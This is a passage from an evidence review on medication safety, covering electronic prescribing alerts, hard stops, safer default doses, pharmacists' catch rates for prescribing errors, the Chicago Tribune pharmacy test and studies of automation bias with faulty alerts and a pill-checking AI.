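It is more useful to count the dangerous orders that remain after a hospital introduces alerts. In *Impact of a commercial order entry system on prescribing errors*, Pontefract, Hodson and colleagues (2018) did this at three English hospitals, before and about six months after the hospitals switched from paper to electronic prescribing. They counted 78 types of high-risk error from an existing expert list of errors that software could prevent. One was giving 4 g of paracetamol in a day to a patient under 50 kg, the error that a fixed adult limit would miss in the 45 kg woman.

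A pharmacist or technician at each hospital reviewed patients' charts for these errors, covering 28,526 prescriptions in all. The researchers calculated the error rate by dividing the number of errors by the number of opportunities to make them. Each paracetamol order, for example, was one opportunity for the weight error. The overall rate fell from 5.0% before the change to 4.0% after it.

| Hospital | On paper | With electronic prescribing |
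|---|---|---|
| Site 1 | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| Site 2 | 4.0% | 4.4% (no significant change) |
| Site 3 | 7.4% | 4.4% |

Sites 1 and 2 had bought the same software, but only one improved. For 35 of the 78 errors, none of the three hospitals had set up any decision support. Pontefract and colleagues found that whether errors occurred depended heavily on how strongly the software restricted the prescriber. The study had no comparison hospitals that stayed on paper, so other changes at the hospitals could have contributed to the results. Staff also chose which patients to review based on convenience.

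*Reducing Prescription Errors Through Information Intervention* (2026), a study from Nanyang Business School in Singapore, has a stronger design. The researchers randomly assigned about 1,700 doctors to a treatment or a control group and analysed nearly 2.81 million prescriptions for interaction errors. They used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in errors over time between the two groups and so removes any trend that affects both equally.

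Doctors who received the intervention made fewer interaction errors, partly because they learned from it. Errors fell even in prescriptions where the doctor had not corrected anything after a warning, and this was true both of errors the doctor had made before and of new ones. The learning effect appeared a few days after the intervention began and grew gradually. The results did not differ significantly by the doctors' sex, specialty or workload.

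News reports attribute a figure of 8.6% to this study but disagree about what it measures. *अब चिकित्सकों की लिखी दवाओं में गलती पकड़ रहा एआई* (2026), an article in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, gives it as the fall in errors. *डिजिटल साथी*, another Amar Ujala article, gives it as the share of potential errors that doctors identified and corrected. A fall in errors would also include mistakes that doctors had learned to avoid, not just those they made and then fixed. The first article also states that 2.8 million prescriptions were corrected, which is roughly the number analysed. Both articles report that busy doctors benefited most, which the paper's workload result contradicts. Given these discrepancies, the 8.6% is not a reliable catch rate.

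Both articles call the tool AI, but the paper calls it an information intervention. An ordinary interaction checker can perform the function they describe. The experiment is good evidence that interaction warnings can change prescribing, but not that AI does this better than older software.

The learning effect is another reason to distrust override rates. Suppose a doctor sees 100 alerts in a month, of which 20 are true. She changes those 20 orders and overrides the other 80 alerts, so her override rate is 80%. If she then learns to avoid 15 of the 20 dangerous combinations, she will see 85 alerts the next month and override 80 of them, so her override rate will rise to 94% because her prescribing has improved.

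### Whether patients are better off

A review of 74 randomized trials in general practice gives the broadest evidence on medication safety software. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Digital systems in general practice could reduce medication errors* (2026), improvements in process measures were 46% more likely with digital systems than in control groups, which mostly received usual care. Process measures describe care, such as whether a doctor prescribes an unsuitable drug or orders a recommended blood test. They don't include injuries, and the 46% figure does not mean that errors fell by 46%.

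The review can't isolate the effect of alerts either. Decision support was used in 59 of the trials, but 39 used reminders and 34 gave doctors feedback on their past prescribing. Systems that combined several components worked better than those with only one, so a surgery that installed only the alerts might see a smaller benefit.

There is much less evidence on injuries. Only five of the 44 studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed assessed clinical outcomes. One reason is that serious injuries from any particular error are rare. The US reports of muscle breakdown described earlier suggest about 3.4 extra reported cases per million simvastatin prescriptions when patients also take a drug that blocks the body from breaking down simvastatin. Even if all 2.81 million prescriptions in the Nanyang experiment had been for such a combination, stopping every one would have prevented only about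 ten reported cases.

Co and colleagues cite a study by Leung and colleagues in which each 5% increase in a hospital's Leapfrog score was associated with a 43% lower rate of preventable adverse drug events. If alerts alone caused this and the relationship held, three such increases would cut these events by 81% (1 − 0.57³). That seems far too large an effect for warnings that doctors mostly override. Hospitals with better software settings may also have more pharmacists or better safety procedures, which could account for much of the difference.

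Two recent US trials tested prompts about drugs that are risky for older people. The first concerned antipsychotics, which can treat severe behavioural symptoms in patients with dementia but increase their risk of death. CTSA CCOS's *Can Digital Alerts Curb Antipsychotic Prescribing in Dementia Care?* reports that UCLA Health researchers randomized 146 clinicians to test an alert that described this risk and linked to advice on non-drug care. If a clinician went ahead with the prescription, the software filled in a lower dose and a shorter course.

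The alert did not significantly reduce antipsychotic prescribing overall. It seemed to work better for clinicians who prescribed the most, which suggests that hospitals could show it only to them. Emergency visits, hospital admissions and deaths did not increase. However, the trial had only 139 patients and could have missed a modest change in either direction.

The second trial tested prompts for doctors to reconsider sleeping pills, sedatives and similar drugs that patients were already taking. Los Angeles Times' *EHR Behavioral Prompts Increase Medication Deprescribing in Older Adults* reports on 201 primary care doctors and 1,146 patients aged 65 or over. The more successful version prompted doctors to start discussing stopping the drug with the patient, then reminded them at the patient's next visit. Among patients whose doctors received this version, 36.8% had the drugs stopped or reduced,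 compared with 26.8% under usual care.

That is a gain of about ten patients in every hundred, from prompts that gave the doctor time to act. The same approach wouldn't suit a pop-up about clarithromycin and simvastatin, because the doctor has to decide before the patient leaves with the prescription. The researchers received no formal reports of serious adverse events, which is reassuring about the safety of stopping the drugs but doesn't show that the prompts prevented falls or other injuries.

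### Hard stops

If prescribers override too many true alerts, a hospital can turn some of them into nearly hard stops, which block the order in most circumstances but allow certain exceptions. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) tested one in a randomized trial with 1,981 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals, reported in *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert to Prevent a Drug Interaction*. The alert concerned co-trimoxazole and warfarin, an anticoagulant. Co-trimoxazole strengthens warfarin's effect and can cause dangerous bleeding.

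The researchers counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) in the hard-stop group and 20 of 148 (13.5%) in the control group. But the researchers ended the trial early because the hard stop had delayed treatment for four patients who needed it immediately, two of them waiting for co-trimoxazole and two for warfarin.

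If clinicians in the hard-stop group had dropped orders at the control group's rate, they would have dropped about 26 instead of 111, so the block led them to drop about 85 more. Whether that was worth four delays depends on how many of those patients would have bled and how much harm the delays could have done, and the response rates don't measure either. The delays are especially concerning because those patients' doctors had good reason to prescribe the drug and could have gone ahead after an ordinary alert.

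A hard stop makes most sense when no patient could need the order. Vincristine, a cancer drug, is fatal if injected into the fluid around the spine. Co and colleagues report that some hospitals' software offers only the intravenous route for it, so doctors can't select the dangerous route and never see a warning. Hospitals also limit the doses or frequencies that prescribers can choose for certain drugs. These limits need more care, because an unusually high dose is sometimes correct.

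### Tiered alerts

Most interactions lie between these extremes, so many hospitals use tiers, with stronger interruptions for more dangerous orders. Pontefract and colleagues distinguished five levels of support:

- no support at all;
- a warning that the prescriber can pass without giving a reason;
- an order form that fills in the recommended dose, frequency or route;
- a warning that requires a reason;
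- a hard stop.

A hospital then has to decide which interactions belong in the top tiers. AHRQ PSNet's *High-priority drug-drug interactions for use in electronic health records* (2014) describes how an expert panel tried to settle this and agreed on just 15 high-severity interactions. Progress had stalled because clinicians and software designers disagreed about which warnings mattered and feared being held liable for mistakes. Fear of liability tends to favour more alerts, since an injured patient may sue over a missing warning but not an unnecessary one.

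Sorting alerts into tiers does not guarantee that doctors will take the top ones seriously. Doctors at Leuven overrode most top-tier alerts, even though they had to enter a reason and a password each time. These steps made the alerts slower to dismiss but no more relevant.

Moving interactions to a lower tier can also hide true alerts. Suppose the hospital in the earlier example cuts its false alerts from 990 to 99 but also loses 20 of its 80 true ones. The share of alerts that are true rises from 7.5% to 38% (60 of 159). If prescribers acted on 60% of the true alerts before the change, they stopped 48 dangerous orders. To stop more than 48 now, they have to act on more than 80% of the remaining 60, and hospitals can't tell from the override rate alone whether they do.

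### Safer defaults

The order form can prevent some errors before any alert is needed. Wang (2026), in *Immediate reductions, uncertain durability*, studied two changes to the software in the outpatient departments of a large Chinese hospital over 46 months. The form began to fill in a conservative low dose, and its menu of routes listed those recommended in the drug's official leaflet first. Dose-range errors immediately fell by 39.3% (confidence interval 12 to 58%) and route errors by 46.3% (21 to 64%), though both intervals are wide.

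Both kinds of error then rose again, by 0.9% a month for doses and 2.5% a month for routes. If that continued, route errors would return to their earlier level after about two years and dose errors after almost five. Wang could not establish that the defaults were losing their effect, because the change in trend was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for seasonal variation and the study had no comparison hospital.

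A low default is also risky, because a doctor who accepts it without thinking may give too little of a drug. This error could be as hard to spot as the wrong baclofen dose in the English hospital, since a low dose looks cautious. Wang recommends that hospitals regularly reassess their defaults. A useful reassessment would count patients who received too little as well as those who received too much.

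## How many errors do pharmacists catch when they verify prescriptions?

An order that gets past the prescriber and any alerts goes to a pharmacist for clinical verification. In the best-known field test, reporters brought prescriptions for dangerous drug combinations to community pharmacies in and around Illinois, and the pharmacists caught about half. The catch rate for hospital pharmacists is harder to estimate because most hospital studies count the errors pharmacists catch but can't count the ones they miss.

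### What the check involves

In hospital, the pharmacist compares the order with the patient's age, sex, weight, kidney function, allergies and other medicines, and checks whether the dose, route, frequency and duration make sense. *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System*, which compares American and Finnish hospitals, adds that US inspectors expect a pharmacist to review almost every order before the patient gets the drug. Emergencies are an exception because waiting for the review could do more harm than skipping it.

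There is no standard list of what a pharmacist must check, so the depth of the check varies with the pharmacist and the order. In *Design and evaluation of an electronic prospective medication order review system*, Ojha, Anderson and colleagues (2024) measured how long each check took at the Mayo Clinic's hospitals for ten common drugs, including paracetamol, several laxatives and potassium chloride. The median was 10 seconds. A quarter of the checks took four seconds or less, and a quarter took 34 seconds or more.

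Four seconds is long enough to read a drug name and a dose, but hardly long enough to open a laboratory result. The checks may have been less cursory than these times suggest, though, because the researchers calculated the times from the computer's time stamps, and a pharmacist who had just read the patient's record for one order could approve the next few quickly. Most of the ten drugs also have simple rules. But pharmacists may not slow down much for harder orders. Ojha and colleagues cite a study by Dakwa and colleagues that could not establish that verification takes longer for more complex orders.

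A full review of a patient takes far longer. *How Do Pharmacists Distribute Their Work Time during a Clinical Intervention Trial?* reports that pharmacists in two Norwegian emergency departments spent an average of 14 minutes and 39 seconds on each patient. They spent part of that time asking patients, relatives and other pharmacies what the patient was actually taking. At 10 seconds an order, a pharmacist would verify ten orders for the same patient in under two minutes, without speaking to anyone.

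Electronic records can slow pharmacists down. In *The impact of implementing a hospital electronic prescribing and administration system*, pharmacists spent an extra 16 minutes per ten patients screening inpatient medicines after the switch from paper. They saved only two minutes by not having to look for paper charts.

Which errors a pharmacist can find also depends on the information she can see. The table shows how this applies to some of the errors from earlier sections.

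| Error | What the pharmacist needs to see it |
|---|---|
| 900 mg of paracetamol for a 6 kg baby | The baby's age or weight |
| Trimethoprim for a woman on methotrexate | A complete list of her medicines |
| Baclofen liquid at a higher daily dose than the tablets | The previous order |
| Full-dose co-trimoxazole for a small woman with poor kidneys | Her age, weight and creatinine, and the equation behind the kidney result |
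| A drug for the wrong condition | The diagnosis |

This limits the share of errors that pharmacists can catch. In the nursing-home study described earlier, a pharmacist with only a drug list could have caught at most 62.3% of the problems that pharmacists detected.

### The missing denominator

A catch rate is the percentage of prescribing errors that pharmacists correct, but pharmacies usually record only the number corrected, not the total number of errors. Suppose doctors at one hospital make 25 errors in every 1,000 orders and pharmacists correct 20 of them, while doctors at another make 200 and pharmacists correct 40. The second hospital's pharmacists correct twice as many errors, but their catch rate is 20%, compared with 80% at the first.

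The number of interventions can also change even when the prescriptions don't. In one system where software and pharmacists screen prescriptions together, pharmacists rewrote the rule for a single nasal spray, mometasone. Before the change, the system found two to four unsuitable prescriptions for the spray each month. In May, after the change, it found 3,022. Anyone relying on the earlier counts would have concluded that doctors almost never prescribed the spray wrongly.

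The Mayo Clinic figures raise a different problem, deciding what counts as a catch. Of 13,404 orders, pharmacists did not approve 271 (2.0%) as written. Ojha and colleagues examined the 105 of these that a set of automatic rules would have passed. Nearly half involved a schedule change, such as the time of a dose. Others were duplicates, and some had been cancelled by the prescriber before the pharmacist finished. The 2.0% therefore includes administrative changes and some corrections that pharmacists didn't make.

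The same study treated the pharmacist's decision as correct. The rules rejected 5,745 orders that pharmacists had approved, and the researchers counted all of these as cases where the rules were too strict. That was probably true of most of them, since the team had made the rules cautious on purpose. But the researchers checked patients' charts only where the pharmacist had rejected an order and the rules had approved it. If a pharmacist had approved a wrong dose that the rules rejected, the study would have counted it as the software's mistake.

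To find the errors pharmacists miss, researchers can plant errors or have someone else review the same orders independently. *Medication errors with electronic prescribing (eP)* describes an independent review. A research pharmacist went through every medication order and laboratory test for 25 patients on each of three wards, covering their whole stay, and classified the errors by published criteria. Comparing such a list with the ward pharmacists' interventions would give the share of errors they caught.

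The second reviewer will miss some errors too, but comparing the two reviewers' lists can still give an estimate of the total. Suppose the ward pharmacist finds 40 errors, the research pharmacist finds 30, and 20 are on both lists. The ward pharmacist caught 20 of her colleague's 30 errors, which suggests a catch rate of two-thirds. If she caught two-thirds of all the errors, there were 40 ÷ ⅔, or 60, in total. Together the two found 50, so they both missed about ten.

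This calculation works only if an error that is hard for one reviewer to catch is no harder than average for the other. That is rarely true when pharmacists read the same record. If methotrexate is missing from the medication list, for example, neither will find the interaction, and the calculation will leave it out. The two-thirds estimate is therefore probably too high.

Some hospitals already have a second pharmacist check orders. *Evaluation of the implementation effect of pre-audit of inpatient medical orders* describes a Chinese hospital where rule-based software screens each order, a reviewing pharmacist decides which alerts are real, and the dispensing pharmacist makes a final check that includes orders the earlier stages wrongly passed. The errors found in this final check are a minimum count of what the earlier stages missed, because nobody checks after the dispensing pharmacist.

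### The Chicago Tribune's test

In 2016 the Chicago Tribune tested whether pharmacists would warn customers whose prescriptions paired drugs that interact dangerously. According to CJR's *How The Chicago Tribune used ‘rock-solid science’ to shake up pharmacies* (2017), a Chicago doctor wrote the prescriptions, and 15 members of the newspaper's staff took them to 255 pharmacies in Illinois, Indiana, Wisconsin and Michigan. They gave their real names and answered questions truthfully, but did not say they were journalists.

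Drug Topics' *How good are we* describes a newspaper's test of whether pharmacists catch drug interactions. The newspaper used five drug pairs, three of them potentially fatal. Two academic experts on interactions helped with the project and called the pairs "no-brainers". Pharmacists caught the problem in 48% of the tests.

The 48% is the share of errors caught, because every test contained one. With 255 tests, chance alone could move it by about six percentage points either way. The task was easier than many in ordinary practice. Both prescriptions went to the same pharmacy, so neither drug was missing from the list, and a pharmacist could see the danger from the two drug names alone.

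Results differed between companies. *The Breakthrough Uncovering Danger at the Pharmacy Counter*, from ProPublica, reports that CVS pharmacies failed 63% of their tests, while Walgreens failed almost a third. Consumerist's *Pharmacists Will Hand Over Drug Combinations That Could Kill You* (2016) reports that independent pharmacies failed 23 of 32 tests (72%), which leaves the chains with a combined failure rate of about half. The wide gap between CVS and Walgreens suggests that procedures and software matter as well as the pharmacist's skill.

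The test can't show where the check failed. The pharmacy's software may have given no alert, or the pharmacist may have dismissed one. She may also have noticed the combination, assumed that the doctor knew about it, and said nothing. Ray Long, one of the reporters, favoured the second explanation, saying in NPR Illinois' *Many Pharmacists Fail To Warn Of Toxic Drug Interactions* (2016) that pharmacists see so many flags, including ones about insurance, that they become immune to them. This is plausible, but the newspaper did not measure it.

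In an earlier test of the software alone, between December 2008 and November 2009, researchers visited 64 pharmacies in Arizona and entered orders for a fictitious patient on 18 medicines. The medicines included 13 pairs with important interactions and six harmless pairs. The software at the typical pharmacy flagged 85% of the well-established interactions, but at the worst pharmacy it flagged only 23%. The software classified all the eligible pairs correctly at only 18 of the 64 pharmacies.

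If the Tribune's pharmacies had used software as good as the typical Arizona system, and pharmacists had acted on every alert, they would have caught about 85% of the pairs. Missing alerts would then explain 15 of the 52 percentage points of failure, and what people did after an alert would explain the rest. This is only a rough estimate, because the two tests covered different drugs, years and states. It probably overstates the software's share, since the Tribune chose interactions that any good knowledge base should contain.

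Pharmacists may also misjudge what their software checks. Hines, Saverno and colleagues (2011) found in *Pharmacists' awareness of clinical decision support in pharmacy information systems* that pharmacists had limited awareness of their own systems' functions. Pharmacists who wrongly believe that the computer checks for a problem may not check for it themselves.

### Before and after 2016

Picayune Item's *Don’t rely on pharmacies to catch drug interactions, part 1* reports that U.S. News & World Report sent reporters to pharmacies in seven cities in 1996, and that well over half of the pharmacies failed to warn them. Pharmacy software spread and improved over the next 20 years, but about half of pharmacies still failed the Tribune's test in 2016. The two tests used different drugs and cities, so they can't establish a trend.

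The American Pharmacists Association replied in *My letter to the Chicago Tribune*, which stressed pharmacists' dedication and said that the story pointed to the factors that keep them from fulfilling their potential. CJR reports that CVS, Walgreens and Walmart promised changes covering 22,000 shops, including training for 123,000 pharmacists and technicians. CVS and Walmart also planned to update their alert systems, according to Consumerist. Only a repeat of the test could show whether any of these changes raised the catch rate.

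Recent surveys don't measure how many errors pharmacists catch. In *Evaluation of community pharmacists’ knowledge and real-world practices in drug interaction management* (2026), 92.4% of 356 community pharmacists were somewhat or very confident that they could identify interactions, but only 52.0% said they always checked for them before dispensing. Even if their confidence is justified, pharmacists can't catch interactions they don't check for. The answers are also self-reported, and people tend to overstate how often they follow the rules.

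A survey from the Jazan region of Saudi Arabia, *Drug-Drug Interaction Knowledge, Practices, and Barriers in Community Pharmacies* (2026), found that pharmacists who used well-maintained databases such as Micromedex and Lexicomp knew more about interactions than those who used Medscape or no software. The software may have taught them, or pharmacists who already knew more may have chosen better software. The survey tested knowledge without the pressures of a busy counter, which were part of the Tribune's test.

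### Errors that pass hospital verification

Hospital pharmacists have fuller records, but they also let errors through, as the pharmacist who approved 38½ tablets of co-trimoxazole did. *Evaluating Risk Factors to Commit Medication Errors in Hospital Pharmacy Operations* examined such errors from July 2011 to June 2012. Fifty pharmacists verified 1,887,751 orders, and staff reported 92 errors that had passed verification, or 4.87 per 100,000 orders.

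The 92 errors don't give us a miss rate because they come from a voluntary reporting system. Somebody had to notice each error, recognize that the pharmacist should have stopped it, and fill in a report. If 1% of the orders were wrong when they reached the pharmacists, there were about 18,900 errors. If the 92 reports covered every miss, the pharmacists caught 99.5% of those errors. If staff reported only one miss in 50, the pharmacists missed about 4,600 and caught 76%.

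The kinds of error in the reports also suggest that many errors went unnoticed. Drug Topics' *Pharmacist error rate rises as workload climbs* (2015), which covers the published version of this research from Houston, reports that pneumococcal vaccine was the drug most often involved, accounting for 13% of the reports, because it was ordered twice. Someone can find a second vaccination in the record later, but no such entry reveals a dose that is somewhat too high for a patient's kidneys, and staff may blame the illness if the patient gets worse.

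The reports are more useful for comparing busy and quiet shifts. The error rate rose with the number of orders each pharmacist verified per shift, and was highest above 400 orders. At 400 orders in an eight-hour shift, a pharmacist has an average of 72 seconds per order, including telephone calls, interruptions and breaks. The rate also varied with the type of shift, the day and the number of pharmacists on duty. Pharmacists' age, degree and experience made no statistically significant difference, and 31 of the 50 pharmacists had at least one reported error. These findings are more consistent with a problem in working conditions than with a few careless pharmacists.

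The study doesn't prove that workload causes errors, because shifts with more orders may also have sicker patients, whose treatment is harder to check. On the other hand, staff on a busy shift have less time to report errors, which would make the link with workload look weaker than it is. The study could also have missed a real effect of experience, because it had only 92 errors divided among several groups.

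In *Health Information Technology Use and Patient Safety*, a survey of pharmacists in Nebraska, a third said they had been involved in at least one error in the previous six months, and most attributed such errors to a workload that made them rush. The errors were of every kind, including wrong quantities and product mix-ups, so the results cover all of the pharmacy's work, not just clinical verification.

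### The alerts pharmacists dismiss

Pharmacists' own software adds to their workload. *Evaluation of overridden drug utilization review DUR alerts*, the study of dispensing software mentioned earlier, covered nine outpatient pharmacies in one US health system in late 2024. In three months, 73 pharmacists overrode 93,010 alerts, or about 1,270 each. Only 7.4% of these were about drug interactions. The most common were warnings about duplicate treatment (36.3%), food (28.9%) and allergies (23.7%).

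The pharmacists therefore dismissed about 12 alerts of other kinds for every interaction alert they overrode. Many of these other alerts were avoidable. The software warned of duplicate treatment whenever the record held two active prescriptions from the same class, and it counted expired prescriptions as active. The pharmacists saw little use in food warnings at that stage, since advice about food belongs in the conversation with the patient.

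Pharmacists overrode an alert by clicking one of four buttons. In 89.4% of cases they chose "Clinician Reviewed", the first button in the row. That choice could mean that they had opened the patient's record, phoned the doctor or just clicked the nearest option. The researchers suspect habit, which is likely given the button's position. They did not check whether the overrides were right and left out alerts that led to a changed prescription, so the study provides neither an override rate nor a catch rate.

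### Reviewing what doctors have overridden

Pharmacists have achieved more when they concentrated on a short list of likely problems. At University Hospitals Leuven, pharmacists review doctors' overrides of alerts for very severe drug interactions. Van De Sijpe and colleagues counted 14,320 reviews over two years. Pharmacists advised the doctor to change something in 453 of them (3.2%) and judged that no action was necessary in the rest. Doctors accepted 79.2% of the advice.

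| Overridden alert | Reviewed | Led to advice | Advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newer oral anticoagulant with another anticoagulant | 8,159 | 88 (1.1%) | 100% |
| Two drugs that lengthen the QT interval | 3,959 | 146 (3.7%) | 76% |
| Simvastatin or atorvastatin with a macrolide | 477 | 60 (12.6%) | 64% |
| Quetiapine (an antipsychotic) with a drug that blocks CYP3A4 | 319 | 32 (10.0%) | 76% |
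| Valproic acid (for epilepsy) with a carbapenem antibiotic | 63 | 10 (15.9%) | 80% |
| All very severe interactions | 14,320 | 453 (3.2%) | 79% |

Most doctors who heard from a pharmacist changed their minds, even though they had already overridden an alert about the same drug combination. Doctors initially accepted only 11.8% of the alerts, about a seventh of the acceptance rate for pharmacists' notes. Because the pharmacists wrote only about the cases that mattered, the difference between these rates doesn't show how much more persuasive a note is than an alert.

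If doctors accepted advice at the same rate in all 453 cases, the pharmacists had to review about 40 overrides for each change. Much of this effort went to anticoagulant alerts. Excluding those, the pharmacists gave advice after 5.9% of reviews instead of 3.2%. Even so, the whole service takes the equivalent of only half a full-time pharmacist in a hospital with 1,995 beds.

The share of errors that pharmacists caught is unknown here too, because no second reviewer examined the 13,867 overrides they let stand, and pharmacists reviewed fewer than half of the 33,888 overrides that doctors entered. Some of the missing reviews are probably harmless, because the service mutes an alert for 14 days after a pharmacist reviews it. The study also didn't measure whether the accepted changes prevented any injuries.

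### The PINCER trial

The PINCER trial avoids much of the denominator problem. Avery and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned 72 general practices in England to two groups. In both groups, a computer searched the records for patients with particular hazardous prescriptions and gave the practice feedback on what it found. In one group, a pharmacist also worked with the staff to correct the problems.

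Six months later, the practices with a pharmacist had fewer patients in all three of the trial's main categories of hazard:

- people with a past stomach ulcer who took an anti-inflammatory painkiller without a drug to protect the stomach;
- people with asthma who took a beta blocker, which can narrow the airways;
- older people who took certain heart and blood pressure drugs for a long time without the recommended blood tests.

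Both groups had the computer's feedback, so the difference is good evidence that the pharmacists' work made that feedback useful. The search finds every recorded case that meets its definition, so it counts the hazards that remain as well as those the pharmacist resolves. It can't find hazards that nobody has defined or that depend on facts missing from the record. The trial also measured corrections to prescriptions that patients already had, not checks before a first dose.

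### Where pharmacists catch more

Pharmacists in Leuven and in PINCER started with patients software had selected, whereas a pharmacist verifying routine orders has to find the rare wrong one among hundreds of correct ones. At the Mayo Clinic, 98% of the orders needed no change. With a short list, more of the cases a pharmacist reads have problems, and she has minutes instead of seconds for each. But she won't look at the patients the software left out.

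A pharmacist's access to information also matters, but having more of it doesn't guarantee that she will catch an error. The Tribune's pharmacists could see both drug names and still missed half of the pairs, and the San Francisco pharmacist missed an error despite having a full hospital record. When two drugs on the same list interact, extra data adds little. The pharmacist is more likely to need fewer irrelevant alerts and enough time to read the important one.

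The pharmacist also has to reach someone who can change the order. In the 2026 survey of 356 community pharmacists, the most common barrier to managing interactions was poor communication with prescribers, which 61.8% reported. Lack of time came second, at 29.2%. Half said they contacted the doctor when they found an interaction. The Leuven pharmacists write their advice in the record the doctor is already using, and phone if the risk is serious. A community pharmacist who finds the same problem on a Friday evening may get no answer from the surgery, and then has to choose between withholding a medicine the patient may need and dispensing one she thinks is dangerous.

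## Do reviewers notice when the tool's advice is wrong?

Doctors and pharmacists usually notice when a tool recommends something extreme, but they often miss errors that the tool also misses. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested this with medical students. The students missed 49% of prescribing errors when they worked without alerts and 78% when faulty software failed to flag the error. Later experiments with pharmacists and doctors had more mixed results.

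### Two forms of automation bias

Automation bias leads reviewers to make two kinds of error. They make an error of commission when they follow the tool's wrong advice, and an error of omission when they miss a problem because the tool raised no alert. Cancelling a correct order because of a false alert, for example, is an error of commission that can leave a patient without a drug she needs.

To show that automation bias caused an error, researchers also need to know how many errors of the same kind people catch without the tool.

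According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people follow wrong advice either because they overlook signs that something is wrong or because they believe the software's judgement is better than their own. Lyell and colleagues cite studies in which people opened all the information they needed and still followed the wrong advice. A log showing that a pharmacist opened a kidney result therefore doesn't prove that she compared it with the dose.

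### Why two checks are not independent

The number of errors that both the tool and the reviewer miss is:

errors present × share the tool misses × share the reviewer misses, given that the tool missed them

Suppose 1,000 orders contain errors, the tool misses 20% of them, and a pharmacist working alone misses 30%. If the pharmacist misses 60% of the errors that the tool missed, 120 errors will pass both checks, twice the 60 expected from multiplying the first two rates.

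A reviewer may miss more errors because she relies on the same incomplete information as the tool, or because she checks less carefully when the screen shows no warning. Better records would help with the first problem but would not make her check more carefully.

The formula leaves out errors that the tool flags but the reviewer lets through. Any comparison of reviewers with and without a tool has to include them.

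### Prescribing with faulty alerts

Lyell and colleagues gave 120 Australian students in the last two years of medical school a simulated prescribing system with rule-style alerts. Each student treated nine invented patients, prescribing from a list of three or eight medicines that contained one genuine error. One of the nine errors was potentially lethal and five were serious. The researchers told students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check the built-in drug reference.

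For three of the patients, there were no alerts. For another three, the software flagged the error. For the rest, it missed the error and raised a false alert about a safe medicine. The table, calculated from the study's counts, shows how many errors students missed per 100 cases.

| Type of error | No alerts | Correct alert | Faulty alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug | 17.6 | 2.1 | 32.6 |
| Wrong dose | 17.0 | 2.7 | 20.2 |
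| Drug interaction | 8.6 | 2.1 | 16.9 |
| Duplicate treatment | 5.9 | 1.5 | 8.1 |
| All types | 49.1 | 8.3 | 77.8 |

Students missed almost twice as many interactions with the faulty software, and about a fifth more dose errors. They also followed 64.3% of the false alerts, leaving out a medicine the patient needed. Without alerts, they left out a safe medicine in 7.4% of cases.

The 77.8% probably overstates the effect of a missing alert alone, because the faulty software also flagged a different medicine, and a student who had already dealt with one apparent error may have stopped looking. The researchers interrupted students while they were viewing drug information in 116 of 120 cases with faulty alerts, compared with 84 of 120 without alerts. Students given faulty alerts therefore nearly always opened the reference, but many may have looked up the wrong drug. A version of the experiment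 in which the software missed the error and raised no other alert would separate the two effects.

Neither the interruptions nor the longer medication lists made automation bias worse. The students had little prescribing experience and couldn't harm a real patient, so the percentages shouldn't be applied to experienced doctors.

### The Michigan trial

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) tested a product check, in which 30 US pharmacists compared a photograph of the pills in a filled vial with a reference picture of the prescribed medicine, then accepted or rejected the vial. Each pharmacist did 100 checks alone and 100 with help from an AI that identifies pills from photographs. The researchers randomized which set came first.

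Half the pharmacists saw only ticks or crosses showing whether the imprint, colour, shape and score line matched. The other half also saw a chart of the AI's uncertainty. To produce it, the software analysed each photograph 50 times with parts of its network randomly switched off. The more the results varied, the greater the uncertainty.

The AI's normal accuracy is 98%, but the researchers lowered it to 79% by including more photographs it had misidentified. In three cases the AI misidentified the pills but was still right to reject the vial, which left 18 wrong recommendations in 100. The table shows how often pharmacists made the correct decision.

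| Vial and AI advice | Vials per pharmacist | No AI | Plain advice | Uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misfilled, AI rejects it | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Misfilled, AI accepts it | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Correct, AI accepts it | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Correct, AI rejects it | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

(The figures without AI come from a separate set of 76 correct and 24 misfilled vials, so the same figure appears twice for each kind.)

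The AI helped overall. For every 100 vials in the trial, pharmacists working alone accepted about 4.5 misfills, compared with 2.3 with plain advice and 1.2 with the uncertainty chart. But pharmacists with the chart also rejected 5.7 correct vials per 100, compared with 3.5 with plain advice and 4.1 with no AI. In a pharmacy, each wrong rejection would mean an unnecessary second check.

The evidence on wrong approvals is much weaker. Each group had 15 pharmacists, and each pharmacist saw two wrong approvals, so 76.7% is 23 of 30 decisions and 83.3% is 25 of 30. A difference of two decisions could easily be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for 23 of 30 is about 59 to 88%, which includes the 81.2% that pharmacists achieved alone. Even that interval is too narrow, because all the decisions concerned the same two vials.

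Those vials may also have been unusually difficult. The researchers took them from photographs that the AI had misidentified, and people may have trouble telling apart the same pills that the AI confuses. A lower catch rate could therefore reflect harder pictures rather than misplaced trust in the AI. The trial gives stronger evidence that false alarms mislead people, because each group made 240 decisions about correct vials that the AI rejected.

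Matching pills is also much simpler than reviewing a dose. Both pictures are on the screen, and the pharmacist doesn't have to interpret a kidney result or work out why the doctor chose the drug.

### Where the pharmacists looked

A companion paper, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists* (2025), used webcams to track the same pharmacists' eye movements. Pharmacists looked first at the AI's ticks and crosses in about 42% of the checks where AI advice was available. In about half the checks with an uncertainty chart, they looked at the chart last.

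The pharmacists still examined the pills, though. They looked at the filled vial for a median of 0.80 seconds both without AI and with plain advice, and 0.92 seconds with the uncertainty chart. The paper suggests that overreliance may explain why they looked for less time with plain advice than with the chart, but the viewing times are weak evidence of this because the median was the same without AI.

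Pharmacists looked at the vial for 1.30 seconds when the advice was wrong and 0.81 seconds when it was right, which suggests that they often noticed a conflict between the advice and the pills. However, 16 of the 18 wrong recommendations were false alarms, so the result mainly shows that pharmacists look more closely after a false alarm. It provides little evidence about whether they also do so when the AI wrongly approves a vial.

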